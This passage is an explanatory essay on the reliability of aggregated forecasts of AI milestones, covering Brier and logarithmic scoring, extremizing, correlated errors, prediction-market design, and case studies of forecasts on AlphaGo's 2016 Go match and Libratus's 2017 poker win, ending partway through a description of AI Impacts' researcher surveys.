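# How reliable are aggregated forecasts of AI milestones in new domains?

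## How a forecast about AI is stated, combined and scored

An aggregated forecast is a single probability or number computed from the judgements of many people or programs, such as the median answer to a survey or the price of a contract in a betting market. Forecasters developed the methods on subjects such as rain and elections, and now apply them to artificial intelligence. Forecasts about AI usually concern a milestone, which is a stated level of performance that an AI system either has or has not reached by a given date. Examples include beating the best human players at the board game Go, winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (a yearly contest for school pupils), and proving the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers).

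A forecast of an AI milestone can be checked only if it names an event, a date and a probability, and has resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event happened. "There is a 10% chance that an AI system wins a gold medal by the end of 2025, going by the organisers' own marking" meets this standard, but "AI is nowhere near real mathematics" doesn't because it gives no date, probability or resolution criteria. A forecast's lead time is the time between making it and the date it is about, which for AI milestones ranges from a few weeks to several decades.

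### Why a missing record matters

A new domain is a field or task in which AI systems have little or no record. Where a record exists, a forecaster can start with trend extrapolation, which means continuing a measured series at its past rate. If the best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) went from 20% to 35% to 50% in successive years, then 65% is a reasonable guess for the next year. In a new domain the series often sits at zero, which gives very little information about how far AI systems are from succeeding. Suppose a proof needs twenty correct steps in a row. A system that gets each step right 70% of the time finishes fewer than one proof in a thousand, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12%, and at 97% it finishes more than half. Someone who counts only finished proofs therefore misses most of the improvement in per-step accuracy.

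Without a trend, forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. The rate depends on which events they count as similar. A forecaster who classes "an AI system proves a famous conjecture" as mathematics starts from a very low yearly rate, because famous conjectures tend to stay open for decades. One who classes it as a hard test for AI systems starts from a far higher rate, because AI systems passed many such tests within a few years of their publication. Both choices are defensible, and there are too few earlier cases of AI systems proving famous conjectures to settle which is better.

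Definitions also cause trouble, because nobody has yet had to decide a borderline case. A question about an AI system winning a gold medal may not specify whether the system must enter officially or only reach a gold-level score, or whether it may take longer than the pupils. Two people who agree about the technology can then give different probabilities because they read the question differently. Criteria can also be clear but measure something other than the question's subject. The magazine Asterisk (2026) gives the example of the betting site Kalshi, which settles its weekly markets on the best AI model using rankings from Arena, a site where users vote on answers. Traders in these markets are therefore forecasting which model users will prefer.

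### Surveys, commentary, platforms and markets

In an expert survey, a research team sends the same questions to a list of people and publishes the median answer. Respondents are usually chosen for their knowledge of the subject, regardless of their forecasting record. The team knows whom it asked, and it hears from people with mild opinions as well as strong ones. But the answers aren't updated as the field changes, respondents normally lose nothing by answering carelessly, and an expert on neural networks may never have made a numerical forecast before.

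Most people encounter AI forecasts in online commentary, such as posts, essays, interviews and threads about product launches. This commentary is a poor input to an aggregate, however clever the commentators are. Hardly any of it contains a number. One reader takes "not any time soon" to mean two years and another takes it to mean twenty, and the writer can later agree with either. Commentators are also self-selected, since people who put the chance of a milestone at 1% or 95% are much more likely to write about it than people who put it at 35%. And commentators read each other, so a hundred posts based on one well-argued essay provide about as much evidence as the essay alone.

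People's estimates converge far less in conversation than those of ideal reasoners would. In theory, ideal reasoners who start from the same prior beliefs and keep telling one another their current estimates must end up with the same estimate. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) compares this result with the evidence on human conversation. An analyst who wants a probability from commentary therefore has to supply the number, the date and the criteria, so the result is partly the analyst's own forecast.

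Metaculus, a forecasting platform where volunteers predict anything from epidemics to AI, specifies each question in advance and collects a probability from each user. It then publishes a community prediction, which is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The weighting reduces the influence of outdated forecasts, since users can revise theirs at any time but often don't. Under one version of the rule, the nth-oldest active forecast had a weight proportional to e^√n, so among a hundred forecasts the newest counted about 19 times as much as the fiftieth-oldest.

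Some research projects recruit superforecasters, people selected for an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Their general record is good, but Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, include a caution in their summary of the literature that bears directly on new domains: the skill does not necessarily transfer from one domain to another. (The same summary is no kinder to subject-matter experts, who are often poor forecasters in their own area.)

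In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 30 cents, observers read the price as a 30% probability. Such a market can stay open for years, as the one on the Olympiad gold medal did. The advantage over a median is that a trader with good evidence can stake more. In a forum comment quoted in *Metaculus and medians*, a user complains that somebody bluffing on a one-user-one-vote platform counts as much as an expert. That's true, but in a market a rich trader who is bluffing counts for more than an expert, at least until someone takes the other side.

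### Scoring rules and calibration

An obvious rule for scoring forecasts, awarding the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses it as an example of a flawed rule. A forecast of 80% earns 0.8 points if the event occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% therefore expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points for saying so, but 0.80 points for saying 100%.

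A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what he or she believes, and *strictly* proper if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) Brier wanted a way to grade weather forecasts that gave forecasters no reason to hedge or "play the system". His answer, for an event that either happens (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0), was the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome:

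Brier score = (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. Complete confidence in the right outcome scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong one scores 1, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2.) Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when p = q.

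The main alternative to Brier's rule is the logarithmic score, which Waghmare and Ziegel credit to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a forecast of p scores −ln p if the event occurs and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Like Brier's rule, it is strictly proper. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, scores its users by Brier's rule, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

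The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters a good deal for unlikely milestones. If an event occurs after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. Lower is better on both. The two rules can also rank forecasters differently. Suppose one milestone out of a hundred comes true. A forecaster who gave each of them one chance in a million has an average Brier score of 0.010, better than the 0.018 of a colleague who gave each of them 10%. On the logarithmic score the colleague does better, with 0.127 against 0.138. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements about imperfect forecasters persist however much data one collects, so whoever compares the forecasters has to decide which errors matter. An organisation preparing for AI capabilities that would be dangerous if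 they arrived without warning probably cares about the difference between 1% and one in a million.

A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 20% happen about 20% of the time. Brier's paper checks this for 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed only about half of the forecasts that put its chance at 80% or more, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. But calibration alone isn't enough. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give the example of someone who announces a 25% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on a quarter of days. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella, because they don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. A scoring rule reflects both calibration and discrimination, which is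 the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that happen.

Calibration also takes many events to measure, and AI milestones come a few at a time. If ten independent events each have a true probability of 10%, there is a 35% chance that none of them happens and a 7% chance that three or more do. A perfectly calibrated panel's probabilities could therefore look much too high or much too low on ten questions. AI milestones are probably not independent either, because one unexpected advance in training methods can bring several forward together. In that case, ten surprises are closer to one piece of evidence about the panel's calibration than to ten.

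### Five forecasts, four answers

Suppose five people give probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60% that an AI system will reach some milestone by a certain date. The group's forecast depends on how these probabilities are combined.

The mean is 21.4% and the median is 10%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p). This is the same as averaging the log-odds, the natural logarithms of the odds. The five log-odds are −3.89, −2.94, −2.20, −0.85 and 0.41. They average −1.90, which converts back to a probability of 13.1%. A fourth method *extremizes* the third by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor larger than one, which pushes the probability away from 50%. With a factor of 2.5, the average log-odds become −4.74 and the probability falls to 0.9%.

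| Method | Probability | Brier, if it happens | Log score, if it happens | Brier, if not | Log score, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.4% | 0.618 | 1.54 | 0.046 | 0.24 |
| Median | 10% | 0.810 | 2.30 | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13.1% | 0.756 | 2.04 | 0.017 | 0.14 |
| The same, extremized by 2.5 | 0.9% | 0.983 | 4.75 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

So the same five opinions can produce a headline figure of "one in five" or "less than one in a hundred", depending on how they are combined, and news reports seldom mention the method. We can't judge which method is better from a single outcome, because the mean looks best if the event happens and the extremized figure looks best if it doesn't.

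The methods also respond differently to odd answers. If the 60% were 99% instead, the median would not change, but the mean would rise to 29.2%. If only the 2% were changed, to 0.01%, the mean would fall only slightly, to 21.0%, but the geometric mean of odds would drop from 13.1% to 4.9%, because 0.01% is very far from the other answers on the log-odds scale. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other four answers were. This is a hazard in surveys about unfamiliar domains, where some people use 0% to mean "I can't imagine it", and it is a decent argument for using the median.

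The Brier score of the mean forecast is never worse than the average of the individual Brier scores. Here, if the event happens, the five people's scores average 0.665, and their mean forecast scores 0.618. The gap of 0.047 equals the variance of the five forecasts, so averaging improves the score only to the extent that the forecasters disagree.

### When extremizing helps

Pushing a combined forecast away from 1/2 can make it more accurate when the forecasters have different evidence. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. An expert who sees one flip come up heads should give a probability of 2/3 that the next flip is heads. Now suppose two experts each report 2/3. If both saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is 2/3. If they saw different flips, two heads have come up, and *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) shows that the right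 forecast is 3/4, higher than either expert's. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) concludes more generally that forecasts should be combined by something like averaging when their evidence overlaps and something more like adding when it is separate.

Baron and colleagues gave the standard account of why this applies to people. They transformed an average probability p into

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

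which is the same as multiplying the log-odds by a. (The 2.5 in the example above is the value they use to draw the curve.) They offer two reasons why a should exceed 1. Near the ends of the scale, errors are lopsided: someone whose honest estimate is 99% can slip down a long way but up by only one point, so noise drags the mean towards 50%. That affects the mean and not the median. The other reason affects both. A sensible forecaster who knows that some of the evidence is out of reach shades the answer towards 50%. Each person is right to do so, but the group between them may hold most of the evidence, and then the group's answer is too timid.

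They tried this on the first year of a large forecasting study, in which 1,973 people answered questions about international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. On the 80 questions with two possible answers, the best value of a ranged from 1.78 for the median of self-rated experts' forecasts to 3.08 for the mean of self-rated non-experts' forecasts. Experts needed less extremizing, presumably because they thought they were missing less information. Extremizing cut the Brier score of the experts' mean by about a fifth, from 0.187 to 0.148. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) developed a log-odds version and found that it beat several widely used methods on 69 geopolitical events with more than 1,300 forecasters. When Alur and colleagues pooled ten forecasts per question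 from language-model agents, a log-odds pool extremized by √3 also beat the mean, scoring 0.1085 against 0.1140.

### When extremizing hurts

Extremizing most clearly does harm when the crowd is on the wrong side of 50%. In the five-person example, it raised the logarithmic penalty from 2.04 to 4.75 once the event happened. Baron and colleagues found that some questions ended so surprisingly that the best a for them was negative, which flips the crowd's forecast to the other side of 50%. They chose one value for the whole set, so gains on the ordinary questions had to make up for losses on the surprising ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common surprises are. Moving from 13.1% to 0.9% improves the expected Brier score only if events of this sort happen less than about 7% of the time, and the expected logarithmic score only below about 4.6%. Forecasters can estimate that rate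 for elections and ceasefires from many past questions, but they have to guess it for AI milestones in a new domain because no such record exists.

Extremizing usually moves an average forecast away from 50%, which can be the wrong direction. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) argues that the forecast should move away from the base rate, the probability that everyone would have given before looking at any particular evidence. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about one day in ten, a 40% forecast of rain is therefore more extreme than a 30% forecast. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) makes the same point with a base rate of 20% and an average forecast of 30%. The forecasters have found reasons to go above 20%, so pooling their reasons should raise the forecast above 30%, but moving it away from 50%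 lowers it.

Extremizing the five forecasters' pooled 13.1% by the same factor of 2.5 gives 0.9% when measured from a centre of 50%, but 42% when measured from a base rate of 5%. Only the assumed starting point differs, and a new domain lacks a base rate. Methodically minded forecasters see this as a reason for restraint. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* adds that the factor is a free parameter, so an analyst can tune it to fit past results.

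Extremizing makes sense to the extent that forecasters have different information. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that the right amount of extremizing shrinks as experts share more of their information, and that in some cases the best aggregate is less extreme than the average. On a platform that displays the current community prediction, forecasters have already absorbed some of one another's evidence, so extremizing may push the aggregate too far. Alongside its community median, Metaculus has published an aggregate that weights users by past performance and extremizes. The difference in accuracy over all questions was small. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports Brier scores of 0.122 for this aggregate and 0.127 for the median.

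### Why more forecasters do not cure shared error

Surveying 300 people instead of a panel of ten improves a forecast less when the people surveyed tend to make the same mistakes.

Let each of n forecasters have an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. One way to picture ρ is as the share of the error variance that comes from something everyone has in common, say a belief that a certain kind of reasoning is beyond current systems. The variance of the average is (1/n²) times the sum of n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each of size ρσ². That simplifies to

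σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Only the second part shrinks as the panel grows. With ρ = 0.5, averaging ten forecasters leaves 55% of a single person's error variance and averaging 300 leaves 50.2%, so the other 290 people reduce it by about five percentage points. Those 300 people are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 1.99 independent forecasters.

The same expression appears in the theory of extremizing. In the model of Lichtendahl and colleagues, each of k interchangeable experts gets a weight of 1/((k − 1)ρ + 1), apart from some rescaling, and the weights add up to the effective number of independent experts. With no correlation, five experts' departures from the base rate add up in full. With perfect correlation, the weights sum to 1 and the aggregate is a plain average. In this simple model, extremizing by a factor of 2.5 therefore means claiming that the crowd has as much separate evidence as two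 and a half independent experts. That may be optimistic for questions about a technology that everyone reads about in the same few announcements.

The people running the survey can't see the shared error, because the spread of answers reflects only the private part of each expert's error. If ρ = 0.5, the standard error of the 300 answers, computed in the ordinary way, would be about 0.04σ. The true typical error is 0.71σ, seventeen times as large. Experts would agree just as closely if they all relied on one wrong assumption as they would if they were all right.

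Combining more forecasts from the same program also brings diminishing returns. Alur and colleagues found that their system's Brier score fell sharply as they went from one forecast per question to five, but only modestly from five to fifteen. On another question set, averaging ten runs lowered the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. Some of the remaining error came from real uncertainty about the world, which no method removes, but runs of a similar system also tend to miss the same things.

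### How a market arrives at a price

Markets instead let people weight themselves by how much money they bet. In an ordinary market, every trade needs a partner, and there may be none for an obscure question about AI. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a solution in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) and developed it more fully in the 2007 paper. His *logarithmic market scoring rule* is an automated market maker, a program that will always trade, at prices derived from the logarithmic score.

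The market always displays a probability, which anyone may replace with a new one. When the question resolves, each trader receives the score of their new probability minus the score of the one it replaced. The score is b·ln(probability given to what happened), where b is a constant that the sponsor chooses. Because the logarithmic score is proper, a trader who cares only about expected winnings and believes the probability is 20% does best by moving the displayed probability to 20%.

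If b = 100 and a trader moves the price from 5% to 50%, the trader gains 100·ln(0.50/0.05), about 230 units, if the event happens and loses 100·ln(0.95/0.50), about 64 units, if it doesn't. In practice the trader pays the 64 units at the start and receives 294 contracts, each worth one unit if the event happens. The contracts cost 0.22 units each on average, since each purchase raises the price of the next. A trader who is right that the chance is 50% expects to make 83 units. A trader who moved the price to make a headline, when the true chance was 5%, expects to lose 49 units, and anyone who notices can profit by pushing the price back.

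The payments to successive traders cancel, apart from the first and last prices, so the sponsor's loss doesn't depend on how many people traded in between. A sponsor who opens at 5% with b = 100 can lose at most 300 units, if traders push the price close to 100% and the event then happens. If 5% was a fair opening, the expected loss is at most about 20 units. This bounded subsidy separates Hanson's design from a plain betting market, where one trader's gain is another's loss. The constant b determines how much money it takes to move the price. With b = 10, moving it from 5% to 50% costs 6.4 units instead of 64, so one enthusiast can shift the price with little money, and the reward for correcting it is just as small.

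### Thin trading and tied-up money

A market price is reliable only if traders have enough reason to correct it. Suppose the market stands at 5% and a careful trader concludes that the true probability is 1%. With b = 100, moving the price to 1% risks 161 units to win 4.1, for an expected profit of 2.5. If reaching that estimate takes an afternoon of reading, the profit is too little to justify the work, and a sensible trader will do something else. On an exchange without a market maker, the trader also needs someone willing to take the other side. When few people are, the lowest offer to sell may be far above the highest bid to buy. Observers usually quote the midpoint between the two as the probability, although it does not represent any trader's estimate.

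Asterisk analyzed trading from January 2024 to March 2026 on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest real-money sites in its analysis. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, roughly a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Shorter markets showed no statistically significant relation between trading volume and accuracy, perhaps because a few people wagering thousands of dollars each can produce a large volume. (The article's author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, a competitor of sorts.) Some markets with little trading were badly wrong. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID-19 that averaged about $8,000 in trades. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000, and it resolved "Yes".

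Market prices are also less informative for distant questions, however many traders there are, because money is tied up until the question resolves. Suppose everybody agrees that a milestone has a 1% chance of arriving within three years, a contract on it pays $1, and money in the bank earns 4% a year. If "Yes" trades at 5 cents, "No" costs 95 cents and returns 99 cents on average after three years. The same 95 cents in the bank would grow to $1.07, so nobody buys "No". Buying "No" beats the bank only below 88 cents, which means a "Yes" price above 12 cents, and buying "Yes" beats it only below 0.9 cents. Between those two "Yes" prices, people who all believe 1% have no reason to trade, so the price stays where the last trade left it. The gap closes if the site pays interest on stakes, and it is negligible for a question that resolves next week.

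The resulting error tends to make low prices too high. If traders thought the chance was 20%, a 5-cent contract would be worth buying even after three years of lost interest, and they would buy until the price rose. A market price of 5% on a distant milestone is therefore fair evidence that informed traders don't believe the chance is 20%, but it does almost nothing to rule out that they think it is 1%.

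## Go in 2016 and poker in 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had dominated the game for a decade. AlphaGo won 4–1. In the weeks before the match, people forecast the result on two forecasting platforms, a betting site and Go forums, and in the press, so the match allows an early comparison between these sources.

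### Estimates before 2016

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) gives the number of possible moves per turn as more than 250, against roughly 40 in chess. Programmers also struggled to write a rule for judging who was ahead. A chess program can add up the values of the pieces, but the value of a Go stone depends on all the other stones. From about 2005, programs instead judged a position by playing many random games from it to the end and counting the wins.

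These difficulties led to some very long forecasts. In 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, the New York Times suggested that Go might take a hundred years or more, in a passage quoted in *Notch one more for computers*. David Levy, a chess player who had correctly predicted that a program would beat the world champion in 1997, told people for years that Go would take until about 2035. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he said that strong Go players often can't explain why a move is good, so he didn't see how programmers could extract their knowledge. AlphaGo learned from millions of positions in human games and then from playing against itself, so it didn't need those explanations.

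Forecasters who extended a trend did better, at least some of the time. The program Zen rose from 1-dan to 5-dan on an online Go server between 2009 and 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012). (Strong players are ranked in dan, with separate scales for amateurs and professionals.) In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, judged to be off by one year. But progress then slowed, and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, assuming an improvement of one dan a year, estimated that superhuman play was about a decade away.

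"Another ten years" was also the figure the press quoted most often, partly because Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had said something like it. Brundage doubted that it represented expert opinion. He knew of no rigorous attempt to collect forecasts about Go, and a survey of machine-learning researchers that included the game came only later. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, told him that Go would take five years at most.

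### Two readings of the same games

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in private. On 22 December a Metaculus user called Adrian opened the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015). DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win, together with the challenge to Lee, on 27 January 2016. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the community gave the question 30% before the announcement and 90% afterwards. The earlier forecasters were estimating the chance of a feat that DeepMind had already achieved, though 30% wasn't absurd for a single calendar year.

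Go players studied the five games move by move. Fan was a 2-dan professional and Lee a 9-dan, the highest rank. Kierulf, who develops Go software, drew on professionals' commentaries in *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo* to list AlphaGo's faults. It copied standard patterns where they didn't quite fit, and it seemed to undervalue the initiative. Fan had also won two of five faster, informal games. Kierulf concluded that the October version was weaker than Lee. He listed several ways DeepMind could improve it by March, such as training on 100 million positions instead of 30 million, but still expected Lee to win the match and lose only a game or two.

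Brundage, an AI policy researcher, looked mainly at DeepMind's published tests of how AlphaGo's strength depended on its hardware, rather than the moves. The tests used Elo ratings, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. At two seconds per move, AlphaGo's rating ran from around 2200 on the smallest setup to well over 3000 on the largest. Brundage extended the trend to roughly five minutes of calculation per move, closer to match conditions, and reached about 3500, which was near Lee's level. This assumed that extra computing would continue to raise the rating at the same rate, which he admitted it might not. On the other hand, it left out every improvement to the program since October. On 8 March he gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" but did not give a number.

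Forecasts didn't divide neatly between Go players and AI researchers. In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, and David Fotland, who had written a Go program, predicted that Lee Sedol would win. Schaeffer thought AlphaGo lacked experience and might need another year or two. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, told Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, that he couldn't confidently predict that human supremacy would last much longer. Hajin Lee, a Go professional and secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. She had first assumed that the challengers didn't know how strong Lee Sedol was, but changed her mind after hearing more about the program.

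### Forecasts for the match

On 22 February, Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He thought AlphaGo was slightly weaker than he was and hadn't had time to improve, though he wouldn't vouch for the result in a year or two (Youkyung Lee, 2016, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*). By 8 March he had learned more about how the program worked, and he told reporters that he might not win by such a large margin (Le Roux and Mollard, 2016, *Game over?*).

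Most voters in a poll on the Go forum Life in 19x19 agreed with him. Uberdude (2016) opened the poll, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, in late January, and it eventually drew 113 votes, 71% for Lee and 20% for AlphaGo. The 20% probably overstates support for AlphaGo before the match, because Uberdude counted 17 votes for it after the first game and the later total is 23, so some people seem to have voted for it after watching it win.

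The numerical forecasts were more favourable to AlphaGo. The table gives the Brier score of each one (lower is better).

| Forecast | Date in 2016 | Chance of AlphaGo winning | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hajin Lee, Go professional | 27 January | 50% | 0.25 |
| A superforecaster on Good Judgment Open | early February | 5% | 0.90 |
| Another superforecaster on the same site | early February | 8% | 0.85 |
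| BitBet, a bitcoin betting site | shortly before the match | about 50% | 0.25 |
| Good Judgment Open, all users | 8 March | 65% | 0.12 |
| Metaculus, all users | 8 March | 64% | 0.13 |

The BitBet price deserves little weight because a bet on Lee also depended on the site paying out. Forum members who expected Lee to win easily noticed that even odds were a bargain, but one of them pointed out that BitBet had suspended its payouts.

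The superforecaster who gave 5% had thought hard about the question and ranked it among his five most confident forecasts out of about fifty. He argued on Good Judgment Open that Lee was much stronger than Fan, who would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee but had beaten AlphaGo in two informal games. He then used chess as a base rate. Chess programs took nine years to go from first beating an International Master, a strong but not elite player, to beating Kasparov, and AlphaGo would have five months. He also relied on Myungwan Kim, a 9-dan professional, who argued that a program playing mostly against itself would stop improving.

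Another user replied that DeepMind had picked the date. If its researchers believed they had a 5% chance, they could have scheduled the match for April or May, and they would hardly have offered a $1 million prize. The superforecaster answered that he didn't want to read too much into DeepMind's actions, which I think was his biggest mistake.

DeepMind might have accepted a low chance of winning for the publicity, but waiting another month or two would have done it little harm, so the early date was evidence that its private tests were going well.

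The superforecaster who gave 8% admitted on Good Judgment Open that part of his number was "playing the game". This doesn't improve the expected Brier score, but a forecaster who wants to top a leaderboard can gain by differing from the crowd, because forecasters who agree with everyone else don't move up the rankings.

### Five months of unseen improvement

The Go players' assessment of the October program was sound. Before the match, the French science magazine CNRS News reported that DeepMind's own engineers accepted that this version would have lost to Lee. The engineers added that the current version was much stronger, and only they could test it.

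The mistake was to treat the last public performance of a fast-improving system as a good guide to the next one. A forecast for March needed an estimate of AlphaGo's strength in October and an estimate of how much it would gain in five months. The published games were informative about its strength but contained almost nothing about its rate of improvement. Many people filled the gap with the pace of chess programs or of human players, although the evidence from Go itself pointed to something faster. Facebook's program darkfmcts3, for instance, had gained two or three dan in a few months, as Brundage noted. (Markets on the release of new AI models face the same problem of hidden progress.)

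Some forum members recognized the difficulty and still voted for Lee. One of them, CutFirstThinkLater, argued that a close match was unlikely. He reasoned that top professionals are similar in strength because they are all near a human limit, but a program's strength need not be near that limit, so AlphaGo would probably be clearly weaker or clearly stronger than Lee. He thought professionals were underestimating AlphaGo, but he gave Lee a slight edge.

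### How opinion moved during play

AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March. It started a fight early, whereas it had played calmly against Fan, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Even after that win, one online commenter saw odds that made AlphaGo only about a 3-to-2 favourite for the second game, which it also won.

Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) closed early on 12 March with 571 forecasters and a final forecast of 98%. AlphaGo was already 2–0 up when they made that forecast, and Lee needed three wins in a row, so the 65% from before the match is a better measure of the forecasters' accuracy.

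After the second game, 73 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave Lee a 25% chance. If the games were independent and equally hard, that implies about 9% per game, since 1 − 0.91³ is roughly 0.25. Lee lost the third game and won the fourth, with a move that a professional commentator quoted in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* called brilliant. AlphaGo won the fifth. The following year, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017) was 1%, and no human beat AlphaGo that year.

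### Libratus and the poker odds

Ten months after the Go match, four leading professionals began playing 120,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em, with no limit on bets, against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. Unlike Go, poker involves hidden cards and bluffing, so success at Go was weak evidence of how a program would do at poker. The university's previous program, Claudico, had lost to professionals in 2015.

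Betting sites put the odds against Libratus at between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1, according to Carnegie Mellon University. That implies a 17% to 20% chance of winning, or slightly less after the bookmaker's margin. The figures come largely from Tuomas Sandholm, who led the project and had some interest in Libratus being seen as the underdog, but IBTimes UK's *Is man or machine better at poker?* also described the early odds as firmly favoring the humans.

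Libratus was ahead after the first day, as Darrow (2017) reported in *In Latest Man Vs. Machine Battle, the Machine is Winning*. Its lead was $159,288 in chips after 23,340 hands. By 49,240 hands the lead had grown to $459,154, according to Spice and Allen (2017) in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*. Libratus therefore gained about 7 chip dollars per hand up to the first count and nearly 12 per hand between the two. Luck could account for some of the difference, but Libratus was also improving during the match. Card Player had explained beforehand that a supercomputer would refine its strategy every night while the professionals slept. Jimmy Chou, one of the professionals, said that they had underestimated Libratus at first and that it got better every day. Carnegie Mellon University announced Libratus's win in *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

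Claudico's defeat was a poor basis for the odds. The match was nearly two years old and involved a different program, and a Good Judgment Open user who had watched it recalled that the professionals' margin wasn't statistically significant. Libratus had meanwhile computed its strategy using about 15 million processor core hours.

### How much two results can prove

The crowds on the two platforms forecast the Go match more accurately than Lee, most of the forum and the two superforecasters did. In poker, the bookmakers and the professionals both favored the losing side, and the bookmakers' odds had a Brier score of 0.64 to 0.69.

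AlphaGo's victory was 13 times as likely under the crowd's 65% as under the superforecaster's 5%. That is decent but not overwhelming evidence against the 5%. Someone who had trusted the superforecaster over the crowd by 10 to 1, because of his record, should have ended up favouring the crowd by only 13 to 10. The result barely distinguishes 65% from Hajin Lee's 50%, because a win was only 1.3 times as likely under the higher figure. The five games don't count as five separate tests, because the main uncertainty in all of them was AlphaGo's strength in March.

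People also remember these two matches because the machines won. Forecasters who backed humans had often been right before. In 1968, Levy bet that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1997, John Tromp, a strong amateur Go player, bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won the deciding match 4–0 in 2010 but lost 3–1 to the program Zen in January 2012.

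## Surveys of machine-learning researchers

In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, worked with academics at Oxford and Yale to ask machine-learning researchers when AI systems would be able to do 32 specific tasks, from playing Angry Birds to proving new theorems, and when they would be able to do everything. AI Impacts has since repeated the survey three times with nearly identical questions. The 2016 respondents expected AI to manage 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years, a period that has now ended.

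### Respondents and questions

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 round. The researchers contacted 1,634 authors from two leading conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and 352 replied (21%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the two later rounds. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the authors at the same two conferences and got 738 replies (17%). In October 2023, it added three conferences and a journal, and 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working addresses replied (15%).

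Some questions are about single tasks. Another is about when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a nearly identical question is about every occupation. All of them concern feasibility, not adoption. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent answers only part of the questionnaire. In 2023 each person received four of 39 tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task, compared with 24 to 52 in 2016.

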